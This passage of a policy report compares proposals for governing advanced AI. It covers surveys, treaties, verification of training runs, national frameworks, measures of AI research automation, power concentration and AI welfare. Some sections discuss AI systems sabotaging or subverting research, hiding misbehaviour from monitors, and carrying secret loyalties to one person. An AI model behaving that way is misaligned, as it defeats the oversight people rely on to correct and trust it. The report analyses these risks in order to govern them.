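| Authorities can cut off chips or electricity to serious repeat offenders | 38% |
| Software inside the AGI lets authorities audit it continuously | 29% |

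Respondents favored rules about how an AGI should behave over the powers needed to check it. A low figure does not always mean opposition. One respondent considered inspections sound but gave them an 8 because they doubted that the UN could carry them out. The high figures should also be read with some caution. Asking an AGI to respect Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics got 60%, slightly more than proof of safety, although Asimov invented the laws for stories about how they go wrong.

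In the requirements questions, the panel rated what a UN agency should do, not whether there should be one. Those ratings therefore don't test the report's claim that most of the panel agreed governance must be both global and national. The ratings of five global models come closer to testing it. These percentages are calculated from the published vote counts, so two are a point lower than the report's.

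| Model | High or very high effectiveness | 50/50 | Low or very low |
|---|---|---|---|
| A body of governments, companies and others, using narrow AI systems to monitor AGI | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| A UN AGI agency that shares some work with existing UN and trade bodies | 46% | 29% | 24% |
| Decentralised AGI that nobody owns | 45% | 30% | 25% |
| The most powerful chips in a few internationally supervised centres | 42% | 23% | 36% |
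| A UN agency with separate divisions for AGI and narrower AI | 41% | 33% | 26% |

The winning model got 90 of 179 votes, just over half. The UN agency did barely better than decentralised AGI, under which such an agency would have little to control. Respondents could rate several models highly, so support for one did not imply opposition to the others, but the study found no agreement on an institution.

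The comments explain some of the split. Sceptics pointed out that the UN had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and land mines, which are easier for inspectors to see than AI. One respondent thought compulsory registration would drive developers into hiding, and preferred to offer those who accept monitoring early access to the best chips. The licensing questions also covered only nonmilitary AGI. Another respondent asked how a civilian agency would control military AGI, and the study has no good answer. A government that wanted to avoid inspection could move its project to the defence ministry.

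### The 2025 panel on AGI

The Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly next convened an expert panel on AGI. The Council consists of the Assembly's former presidents and dates from 1992, according to dw2 (2025), in *Governance of the transition to AGI*. It has influence but no authority over states. Jerome Glenn of the Millennium Project chaired the panel, so its report is not independent support for the earlier study. The Millennium Project's *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* lists Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Lan Xue among the other members, all serving in a personal capacity.

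The panel published its report in May 2025. Its members agreed that developers might well build AGI within five years, according to slides from the Millennium Project (2025). People who think AGI is decades away can still accept the panel's main recommendations. The Club of Rome's *Urgency of creating governance of Artificial General Intelligence* lists two of them: a UN framework convention on AGI and a feasibility study for a UN AGI agency.

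In a framework convention, states agree on shared goals first and negotiate the harder obligations later in protocols. States signed the UN climate convention in 1992, and the first binding emission targets, in the Kyoto Protocol, took effect in 2005. A similar delay would leave an AGI convention without targets until well after the date the panel was worried about.

### What states have agreed

In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration with the European Union at a summit in England. The declaration acknowledged that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, whether intended or not. The signatories promised to cooperate on identifying the risks but left each country to write its own rules. The summit's most lasting product is the International AI Safety Report.

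At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks and to hold back models whose risks they could not keep below limits they had set themselves. Later summits moved away from safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement in Paris in February 2025. The name also changed, from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley to the AI Action Summit in Paris and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi a year later.

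In 2023, Japan started the Hiroshima process within the G7, a group of rich democracies. The process produced a code of conduct for developers that covers testing advanced systems, reporting incidents and protecting models from theft. The code is voluntary, but the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, publishes companies' accounts of how they follow it, which makes the companies easier to compare.

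The UN created a scientific panel and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. Neither body can give orders to states or companies. The panel's 40 experts serve three-year terms (AFP, *UN establishes expert panel to guide global governance of AI*, 2025). Secretary-General António Guterres presented the panel's preliminary report in July 2026 and told governments, "Do not wait" (United Nations, 2026). The first dialogue opened in Geneva the following week, with thousands of participants.

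The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, can bind the countries that ratify it. It requires them to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when people use AI. But it largely exempts national security and sets no safety tests for frontier models, so it does little about the dangers discussed here. The strongest cross-border rules today are the EU's, which bind its member states and anyone who sells AI there.

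### The US and China dialogue

The United States and China held their first AI dialogue under this arrangement in September 2026, as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that month, both governments announced that they would continue the talks and set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are almost identical except that the US statement uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI".

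The US and Chinese governments want different things from international governance. Asked whether dialogue between the two governments would be enough, a Chinese spokesman said the UN should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). President Trump rejects "any form of globalist regulation", quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. A narrow dialogue between the two governments may be about as much as both can accept.

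Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said on 10 November that he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The governments set the next round of talks for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News.

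Deciding what counts as an incident will be hard. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a higher threshold, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. July's attack on Hugging Face would meet Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's.

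Triolo adds that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, which US federal law does not yet do. Even with a strict reporting requirement, a hotline would not have helped in the first days of July's attack, because OpenAI did not yet know about it.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA reports that no written statement included this. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that China's account of the meeting said only that AI should stay under human control, without mentioning limits on military systems. The article also reports that Xi and President Biden agreed in November 2024 that people must keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers far more decisions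 but is vaguer, since a commander who approves a list of 500 targets in a minute would count as taking part.

| Agreement | What it provides | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | Cooperation on identifying risks | Nobody |
| G7 Hiroshima process | A code of conduct for developers | Nobody |
| UN panel and dialogue | Scientific assessments and yearly talks | Nobody outside the two bodies |
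| Council of Europe convention | Protection of human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Countries that ratify it |
| US and China dialogue | Talks and a planned incident channel | Nobody, on the terms published so far |
| Trump and Xi on military AI | A spoken understanding | Nobody |

### Inspection, assessment or joint research

People who want a stronger international institution for AI usually model it on an existing one. Examples include the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities; the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses evidence on climate change; and CERN, the European physics laboratory, which does research that no member could easily afford alone.

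Under the International Atomic Energy Agency's system, a state declares its nuclear material and inspectors check the declaration. They count and seal the material, install cameras and take samples. If their findings don't match the declaration, the agency's board can report the state to the UN Security Council. An AI agency could apply the same system to chips and large training runs.

Nuclear material is easier to police than AI. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and that amount barely changes, whereas better methods steadily reduce the compute needed for a dangerous model. Enriched uranium also leaves traces that inspectors can detect months later, but a thief can copy a model's weights without removing the original. The Millennium Project (2023) called an IAEA-like body easy to understand but probably too static for AGI.

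The political difference may matter more. The IAEA's full inspections apply to countries that gave up nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers choose which of their civilian sites to offer for inspection. An AI agency on the same terms would inspect every country except the leaders, the United States and China. To be covered, both would have to accept more inspection than any nuclear power has accepted from the IAEA.

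IPCC scientists review published research and do not carry out inspections. Governments approve the summary line by line, which makes it hard for them to disown the findings later. The UN's AI panel and the International AI Safety Report already do part of this job. But a full IPCC assessment takes five to seven years, and any AI model it studied would be obsolete by then. Climate scientists also work mostly from public measurements, while a UN panel with no right to see AI companies' internal evidence would know less than METR did at Anthropic.

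Even a panel with perfect evidence would not guarantee action. The IPCC published its first report in 1990, and global emissions are much higher now.

A CERN for AI would pool money, chips and researchers. It could work only on safety, or it could be the only place allowed to build the most advanced systems. The safety version would be useful and fairly uncontroversial, but it would not slow a race. The exclusive version might end the race, but only if every serious rival closed its own projects. This version resembles the plan for supervised computing centres, which received the most low ratings in the Millennium Project's survey. One respondent warned that the centres would tempt hackers.

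CERN's founders agreed in 1953 to avoid military work and publish their results. They could do this because particle physics has little immediate commercial or military value. An international AI laboratory's main result could be a valuable model that is unsafe to publish, so its members would soon argue over who controls it.

### How states could check each other

The Millennium Project asked respondents whether a UN agency should learn from the verification systems of the nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties. Only 28% rated this 9 or 10. The question wrongly implied that the Biological Weapons Convention has a formal verification system. The Soviet Union ratified the convention in 1975 and secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for years. AI can be used for good or harm, just as the same biology laboratory can make a medicine or a weapon, so the convention is a discouraging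 precedent for an AI treaty without inspections.

**Chip registries** would track each advanced chip from the factory to its owner. A few companies make nearly all of these chips, so registering new ones is feasible today, but finding the millions already sold is harder. US prosecutors have brought several cases over Nvidia chips smuggled to China, and owners of smuggled chips are unlikely to register them. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that the US recently restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. A registry would be of limited help with such rented computing power, because it would list the data centre's owner but not the customer.

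**Data-centre inspection** is easiest for big, fast training runs. Suppose a state secretly trains a model with 10^26 operations on Nvidia H100 chips, each doing about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. That takes 2.9 million chip-days:

10^26 / (4 × 10^14 × 86,400) ≈ 2.9 × 10^6

To finish in 90 days, the state would need about 32,000 chips. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, they would draw 45 megawatts, enough for a large town. Satellites and electricity records could reveal the site. If the state took two years instead, it would need only 4,000 chips drawing under six megawatts, and the site would look like an ordinary data centre.

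Inspectors who got inside a data center would still have to find out what the chips were doing. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they are training. The developer would keep a record of the whole run, and inspectors would repeat small parts of the training and check whether the snapshots matched. The method could expose a false record without inspectors repeating the entire run, but nobody has used it to enforce a treaty. States would also worry that inspectors might steal the weights.

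**Hardware-based reporting** would use the chips themselves to help verify compliance. The simplest form checks a chip's location. A trusted server sends a signal that only that chip can answer and times the reply. If the reply arrives within two milliseconds of the signal being sent, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away, because nothing travels faster than light. A cheater could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but could not make it seem nearer. This needs little new technology. Features that report what a chip is computing, or block it from joining an illegal cluster, are still largely at the research stage. They would have to withstand attack by a government that has the chip in its own laboratory, and researchers have repeatedly broken secure hardware under those conditions.

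**Whistleblowers** could reveal a project that satellites missed, and they need no new technology. Suppose 500 people work on a secret project and each has a 0.2% chance of exposing it in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one exposes it that year is 1 − 0.998^500, or about 63%. In a police state, each person's chance could be far lower, and shared fear would make their decisions far from independent. Even democracies punish people who reveal state secrets. Israel imprisoned Mordechai Vanunu for 18 years after he exposed its nuclear weapons programme in 1986. California's whistleblower protections cover reports to American authorities, so a treaty would need its own rules for people who contact foreign inspectors.

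These methods work better together than alone. A smuggled chip is missing from the registry but still uses electricity, and a small hidden data centre still needs staff. With present technology, states could probably detect a rush to build a much larger model. They could not yet rule out a slow project on a few thousand chips, or improvements to an existing model, which take less compute.

### Whether national rules are enough

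Many people doubt that an international body is worth the trouble. Most frontier developers are based in the United States or China, so two national laws could cover nearly all of them. National regulators already have courts, police and the power to fine. Jurisdictions with large markets can also extend their rules abroad, as the EU does. Several of the Millennium Project's respondents thought existing international institutions too slow or too political to keep up with AI.

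This argument works well for rules that put a country at little disadvantage. The United States gains nothing from agents that break out of tests, so it has reason to require better containment whatever China does. It has similar reason to require incident reports and audits. The argument is weaker for a rule that would hold back a country's best models, because a rival might use the delay to overtake it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by VOA, thinks China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up.

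A simple game shows what an agreement would have to change. Two countries each choose restraint or racing, and the invented numbers show how good each outcome is for the country choosing.

| Its choice | If the other restrains | If the other races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4, or 2 if racing alone is also dangerous | 1 |

If racing while the other country holds back is worth 4, and mutual restraint is worth 3, each country does better by racing whatever the other does. A treaty then needs penalties as well as inspectors. Cheating gains a country 1, so with a 50% chance of detection the penalty must be greater than 2.

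If racing alone is worth only 2, perhaps because the winner might lose control of its own AI, neither country wants to race against a restrained rival. Each country's main fear is then that the other will cheat. If the other country holds back with probability *p*, restraint is worth 3*p* and racing is worth *p* + 1, so restraint is better when *p* is above one half. Inspections could create that much trust without any penalty for cheating. Scientific assessment could also help by convincing leaders that even the winner would be in danger, since they would then not want to race against a restrained rival.

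Trump doesn't appear to believe it. He called the technology "almost completely good", according to VOA, though he added that it needs watching. Bessent said the two countries should have no illusions about their differences.

One of the Millennium Project's respondents favoured a compromise modelled on civil aviation. Each country licenses its own airlines and pilots, and a UN agency sets common standards and audits how well national authorities apply them. Other countries enforce the standards. The United States, for example, bars airlines from adding American routes if their home country's safety oversight falls short. For AI, governments could refuse advanced chips to countries without adequate rules. This would give the United States considerable leverage for now, but TechRadar reports that Chinese companies are ordering few of the Nvidia chips they are still allowed to buy, while China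 builds its own. Bessent thinks China is many years behind, but the threat will weaken as it catches up.

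## What the frameworks have in common and where they differ

The main frameworks call for much the same paperwork from developers but differ on who can overrule a developer. Of the six in the table, only the EU's rules and California's SB 53 are law. Anthropic has shown its draft bill only to members of Congress, so some of the bill's terms are not public.

| | EU | California | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | OpenAI's limits | Sanders and Casar bill |
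|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 10^25 operations, or designation | 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | 10^26 operations; more duties as revenue and AI spending rise | Very large models, plus revenue or research spending | Perplexity and other measures; no figure yet | Superintelligence; 10^25 operations during the pause |
| Testing before release | Required | Under the developer's own framework | Under the developer's framework, with federal minimums | Required | Monitorability milestone before further pretraining | Review and approval by a new department |
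| Outside evaluation | In the voluntary Code, with exceptions | Disclosure of any use | Yearly audit; licensed verifier for the largest | Regular review by registered evaluators | No verifier named | By the department |
| Incident reports | Two to 15 days under the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in danger | Major incidents | None | None in the sponsors' summaries |
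| Protection of model weights | Required | Described in the framework | Described in the framework | Not public | None | None in the sponsors' summaries |
| Use inside the company | Disputed | Risk summaries to the state | Risk summaries; verifier for the largest | Not public | Limit applies before release | Development itself needs permission |
| Power to stop a model | The Commission | Nobody | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge | The company | The department |
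| Liability | Fines up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million a day; $10 million a day for defying an order | Not public | None | Prison, forfeiture, forced dissolution |

The last row mostly covers punishment rather than compensation. The EU's rules, California's law and the FRONTIER Act give injured people no new right to sue a developer, so victims would have to rely on ordinary negligence law. The only new claim the FRONTIER Act would create is against a verifier, the firm that checked the model, for wilful misconduct.

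### A model that never leaves the company

Suppose a developer with $600 million in yearly revenue trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and uses it only internally, to speed up its own research. If training takes 90 days at a steady rate, the run passes 10^25 operations on day 3 and 10^26 on day 30.

California's law clearly covers this developer from the start of training. Its definition of catastrophic risk, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, includes a developer's own "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model. The company would have to publish a safety framework that covers internal use, follow it, and send the state confidential summaries of the risks. It would not have to publish a transparency report, because it has released nothing. But these heavier duties depend on the previous year's revenue. If the company earned $400 million last year and $600 million this year, they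 would not apply until January.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the company's duties would depend on how much it had spent on AI over three years. If it had spent at least $1 billion, it would count as a large developer and would need a yearly audit and a framework explaining how it decides whether to use a model internally at all. It would normally have to report on the risks of internal use every three months. It would also have to register before developing or operating the model, or pay $10,000 a day. If it had spent less, it would only have to report incidents, though the Secretary of Commerce could still halt the model.

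Either way, the company would not need a licensed verifier, because three years of revenue at this rate come to $1.8 billion, below the $5 billion that triggers the duty. Verifiers must warn the secretary about an imminent catastrophic risk, so without one the secretary would have to rely on the company's own reports or on a tip. An employee could report an incident confidentially through the bill's public channel, but would have no protection from retaliation.

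The text from the U.S. House of Representatives defines a frontier developer to include anyone who has "initiated the training" of a frontier model, but it defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. The company could therefore argue that it has no frontier model until day 30. An emergency order under the same text would cover the halted model and later models trained "in substantial part" on its outputs or weights. It might not cover a successor trained on other data with a better method that the halted model had invented, and such methods are the main product of a model whose job is research.

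The EU's position is less certain. The company plans to exceed the threshold thirtyfold, so if the Act applies, the company must notify the Commission within two weeks of making that plan. But the Commission treats internal use as covered by the Act only in some cases, and it is unclear whether research that improves next year's product is one of them. The Commission could regulate that product once the company sold it, but the faster research would already have happened.

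The Sanders and Casar bill would stop the project on or before day 3. After the pause, the company would need government authorisation to develop the model, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, and decision-makers who recklessly broke the law could go to prison. Casar also wants to halt the capacity "for AI to develop new AI instead of humans", according to the Orlando Advocate's reprint of his statement. The company could argue that its model helps human researchers and does not replace them, but that argument would weaken as staff handed over more of the work to it.

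Anthropic's draft would cover the company if its $600 million came from AI, but it is not public whether the duties would begin with training or only with release. OpenAI's limits would apply only if the company accepted them, regardless of its revenue or compute. If it did, it would have to stop pretraining at the agreed score, but could then use the finished model for the research in question as much as it liked.

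### The shared parts and the real divisions

Four of the six frameworks (the EU's, California's, the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft) would make developers assess severe risks, write down how they manage them and report serious incidents. All four also provide for some outside scrutiny, although California only makes developers disclose whether they use it. Nearly all of GovAI's experts endorsed roughly these practices. Every framework except OpenAI's starts from a model's size or general capability rather than how it is used.

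Frameworks that overlap in this way can still differ in what they would do. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, built a tool that scores policy texts by how strongly they emphasise five aims, including safety, civil rights and competition. They do not claim that it measures whether a policy would work. Two bills could get the same safety score even if only one let an official halt a training run. Carvão and colleagues also report that governments have produced a great deal of AI legislation with little consensus about best practice.

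The frameworks' different triggers matter less than they seem to, because all the current leaders would pass most of the thresholds. The choice of trigger matters more for smaller companies, and for efficient models in a few years.

The frameworks differ more deeply on who decides whether safeguards are good enough. In California, the developer decides. In the EU, the developer decides first, and the Commission can disagree. Under the FRONTIER Act, a licensed verifier would be the first outsider to assess the largest developers, within rules set by an official. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would review developers, but a judge would decide whether to halt a model. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, the government would decide before anyone could go ahead. OpenAI has not proposed who would judge whether a company has met the milestone.

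The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose competent evaluators put the chance of losing control of a model at anywhere from 1% to 30%. In California, the model would keep running. A judge applying Anthropic's draft might well refuse to stop it, while the Secretary of Commerce could halt it provisionally under the FRONTIER Act. The model would probably never get approval under the Sanders and Casar bill. On the burden of proof, OpenAI's limits are closer to that bill than to Anthropic's draft, because a company would have to show that it could monitor its models before pretraining a stronger one. However, no government enforces OpenAI's limits.

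The frameworks also disagree about who, if anyone, should have the power to stop development, as distinct from release. The FRONTIER Act and the Sanders and Casar bill would both give officials that power, and OpenAI wants each company to hold it over its own work. California gives it to nobody, and the EU's power over unreleased models is doubtful. For anyone who mainly worries about recursive self-improvement, this is the most important difference in the table, because a company can improve its models for a long time without releasing one.

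### Measuring the automation of AI research

A rule on recursive self-improvement needs a way to measure how much of the research AI is doing. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 measures. They argue that existing data, mostly benchmark scores, reveal little about how companies use AI or whether people can still supervise it. For example, Alphabet reports that AI generates half of Google's new code, but that figure doesn't show how carefully people review the code.

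The central idea is the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Suppose AI agents write 1,000 changes to a company's software each week, and each change needs half an hour of review. The company needs 500 hours of review, so if its staff do 300, the gap is 200 hours. If the agents then write twice as much and better tools let the staff review twice as much, the company needs 1,000 hours and gets the equivalent of 600. The gap doubles to 400 hours, even though the staff still check 60% of the changes.

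Automation could also narrow the gap. AI agents leave detailed logs, and a company can monitor them continuously, which would be unacceptable with employees. Researchers who no longer write routine code could spend the time checking results or making models more capable. Chan and colleagues also suspect that safety research may be harder to speed up than capabilities research, because progress on safety is harder to measure when a model might be hiding its misbehaviour.

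The table gives some of the measures and the main difficulty with each.

| Measure | What it would show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Share of planted sabotage that monitoring catches | Whether supervision would work against a hostile model | The model acts on instructions in a test, so it may behave differently in real work |
| Use of AI in high-stakes decisions | Whether people still choose research plans and releases | Someone must define a high-stakes decision, and staff report on themselves |
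| Defects in AI-written work, by level of review | Whether checking makes a difference | The company has to label and track the work |
| Attempts by AI to subvert real research | Whether the need for oversight is growing | Companies can count only the attempts they notice |
| Computing as a share of research spending | Whether machines are replacing researchers | The share also rises when chips get more expensive |
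| A list of what AI may do without approval | How much authority the company has delegated | A long list of trivial permissions may matter less than one serious one |

Chan and colleagues want people to read the measures together because no single one is reliable. For example, if a company used AI for more of its important decisions while finding more defects in AI-written work, it would have a problem that someone looking at only one of those numbers would miss. They recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only industry totals, because figures on computing or sabotage attempts could help competitors and attackers.

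Industry totals would protect secrets but could hide a company that had automated nearly everything. A regulator would need each company's figures even if the public saw only the total. California's law and the FRONTIER Act already provide for confidential reports on internal risks, so lawmakers could add a few of these measures without creating a new system. Trahan's proposed disclosure of recursive self-improvement would be an obvious place for them. The safety group Apollo Research has also called for reports to the government on how far companies have automated AI development, according to thezvi.

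### Concentration of power

The experts in the MIT Delphi study chose the centralisation of power as a top concern more often than any other risk except weapons and cyberattacks, but none of the six frameworks covers it as a separate topic.

Leaders have always needed other people to carry out their plans, and those people could refuse. A general planning a coup needs soldiers who will obey, and a company hiding a dangerous project needs engineers who will keep quiet. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could remove this check by doing the work of people who might have refused. It also warns of secret loyalties, in which someone trains a model to serve one person while it appears to serve everyone.

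Chan and colleagues describe a version of this inside AI companies. If automation leaves very few researchers, decisions about dangerous capabilities could fall to "a handful of humans with limited internal or external checks". The earlier example of a secret project shows how much automation could weaken one check, the chance that staff expose the project. With 500 staff, each with a 0.2% chance of exposing it in a year, the chance of exposure was about 63%. If AI replaced 450 of them, it would fall to about 10%.

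The FRONTIER Act comes closest to collecting relevant information, because it would make large developers disclose their owners. Private companies would have to name anyone with a stake of 5% or more, but listed companies would only have to name an owner with at least 50%, which most large listed companies don't have. Control can also depend on voting rights or board seats, which a list of shareholders may not show.

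The same bill excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. This exclusion may be necessary for military work, but it means the bill would do little about an administration that used AI to entrench itself by legal means. The Sanders and Casar bill would at least cover an AI capable of overthrowing the government, whoever controlled it.

Strict rules could also concentrate power. An official who can halt any model has great influence over every company that makes one, and could treat the president's friends more leniently. Carvão and colleagues cite the economist George Stigler's argument that regulation often ends up serving the companies it covers, because those companies have much more at stake than any single voter. Licences that only three companies could obtain would make this worse.

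Davidson and his co-authors want developers to let independent auditors look for secret loyalties, and to share powerful capabilities with several institutions so that no leader has sole access to them. The audits fit easily into the outside evaluations that most frameworks already include. Sharing is harder to reconcile with the other frameworks, because each extra institution with access to a dangerous model is another place from which someone could steal it. Giving courts and legislatures access through a secure service instead of copies of the weights would reduce that risk.

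### Sharing the gains

AI could make a few companies extremely rich while many people lose their jobs. Chan and colleagues warn that faster progress could displace workers more quickly than they can retrain. In a 2024 model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages can rise for years as automation spreads and then collapse once machines can do every task. None of the six frameworks provides for sharing the profits. The FRONTIER Act would charge large developers a fee, but only enough to fund the register.

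That bill's test of benefits against risks also does not account for who benefits, so a model could pass even if the benefits went to shareholders and everyone bore the risk.

*The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits. Suppose a company promised 20% of its profits above 1% of world output. If world output were $110 trillion and the company earned $2 trillion, it would owe 20% of $900 billion, or $180 billion. That is a lot of money for a charity, but divided equally among everyone on earth it is about $22 each, which is very little for someone who has lost a job. Companies might sign readily today because the profits seem remote, but a future board would have strong reasons to try to avoid paying.

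Sam Altman's 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything* suggested a tax, which would not depend on anyone's promise. Large companies would pay 2.5% of their market value every year in shares, which would go into a fund for American adults. A company worth $1 trillion would contribute $25 billion a year, a little under $100 per adult. The total could be substantial because many companies would pay. People would also gain automatically if AI made companies more valuable. But the fund would pay only Americans, and AI could just as easily displace workers in other countries, such as translators in the Philippines.

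The AAAI respondents who wanted public ownership of AGI would go further than either plan. Someone who accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as a normal technology would see less need for any of these proposals, because slow adoption gives ordinary taxes and retraining programs time to work. There is still good reason to settle the terms early, because it is easier to agree on how to share wealth before anyone knows who will own it.

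### The interests of AI systems

A law that lets officials shut down, modify or destroy an AI assumes that doing so does not wrong the AI. That assumption would be false if some AI systems could suffer. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults about subjective experience in AI (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025). By this they meant that a system has a viewpoint of its own from which it experiences things, for example by perceiving its surroundings or feeling pleasure and pain.

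| Median chance that an AI with subjective experience exists | AI researchers | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| In 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| By 2100 | 70% | 60% |

The researchers' average estimate for 2024 was about 12%, well above their median, so a minority must have given high figures. Both groups were also unsure whether anyone could recognise subjective experience in an AI that had it. Their median estimate of the chance was 60%.

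The surveyed researchers' answers on regulation look much like researchers' views on AI in general. 78% rejected the idea that governments should never regulate AI with subjective experience, and 66% opposed a ban. They split 41% to 40% on regulating immediately, while 66% of the public was in favour. Each person saw only half of the policy statements, so these percentages come from roughly 290 researchers and 410 adults.

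Respondents were more willing to give such systems duties than rights. Strong majorities thought the systems should behave honestly and answer for their actions, but few supported letting them vote. Only 35% of researchers would grant them rights to things like energy and maintenance. This combination is slightly odd, because people usually think that someone who can be blamed can also be wronged.

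Anthropic has begun to assess the welfare of its models, while Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft has called research on AI welfare "premature, and frankly dangerous". His worry has some merit, because people who believed that a chatbot was suffering might resist switching it off even when it was dangerous. Ignoring AI welfare is also risky, because companies can run millions of copies of a model, and a mistake could be repeated across all of them.

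For now, a framework could include precautions that take little effort and don't weaken the power to stop a model. For example, developers could keep a halted model's weights instead of deleting them, so that the halt could be reversed. The Sanders and Casar bill, by contrast, provides for destroying any superintelligence. Storing a superintelligence's weights is riskier because someone could steal them, and people might reasonably put their own safety first.

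### Whether people should hand decisions to AI

By late 2026 critics were using the word "handoverism" for the idea of planning to let AI systems take charge. Axios reported that executives at other companies were attacking a view it called common inside Anthropic, "that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI systems". Dario Amodei denied holding any such view, writing in a reply quoted by thezvi that "turning over governance to AI is a terrible idea".

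Amodei compared rule by AI with autocracy, whose defenders have claimed since ancient times that it makes better and faster decisions than democracy. He argued that even if they were right, people should not give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency. thezvi found this consistent with Amodei's other public statements. The closest thing to contrary evidence was a slide from a 2023 Anthropic presentation that Amodei did not give.

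On the other side, an OpenAI employee who posts as roon wrote that "it is easy to be against handoff in principle". He argued that for decades the organisations that bet on machines have done best, and that whatever their original goals, they end up giving more of themselves to the machines. This prediction about competition doesn't show that the result would be good. But it is a serious difficulty for Amodei, because a company that waits for a committee may lose to one whose AI decides in a second, even if both would rather keep people in charge.

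An older moral case for delegation comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which describes a superintelligence that would do what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster". Such a system might avoid mistakes that voters and politicians make. Yudkowsky does not think anyone knows how to build it safely, and he now wants development to stop.

The biotechnology writer Ruxandra Teslo objects to the aim itself, saying that "for the first time, the stated goal of tech is to reduce human agency". The AI researcher Boaz Barak also wants people to stay in control, and would use well-behaved AI to monitor other AI and stay ahead of it. thezvi praises Barak's account but notes that it needs a cap on the speed of progress, which Barak doesn't know how to set. thezvi also opposes handing control to AI, but thinks every alternative except not building superintelligence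 is worse or unstable.

Much of the argument is about where ordinary delegation to AI ends. Amodei distinguishes handing over government from letting AI carry out whole tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He calls his view of automating such tasks "mixed". He expects it to save many lives, but thinks society may want to slow some uses to protect jobs, and that people should be careful about trusting AI with research on its own safety. He also repeats Anthropic's position that it would not be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision, and his critics at OpenAI seem to agree.

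People could still lose control without deciding to give it up. Suppose a government lets an AI run the electricity grid but keeps the legal right to overrule it. Over ten years, the engineers retire and nobody replaces them. The government can still overrule the AI, but it has no one to ask whether doing so would black out a city. A framework meant to keep people in charge would therefore have to preserve their expertise as well as their veto. Two of the measures Chan and colleagues propose would help to detect this loss of control. A list of permissions would show which decisions an AI can make alone, and records of how staff spend their time would show whether anyone is seriously reviewing the rest.
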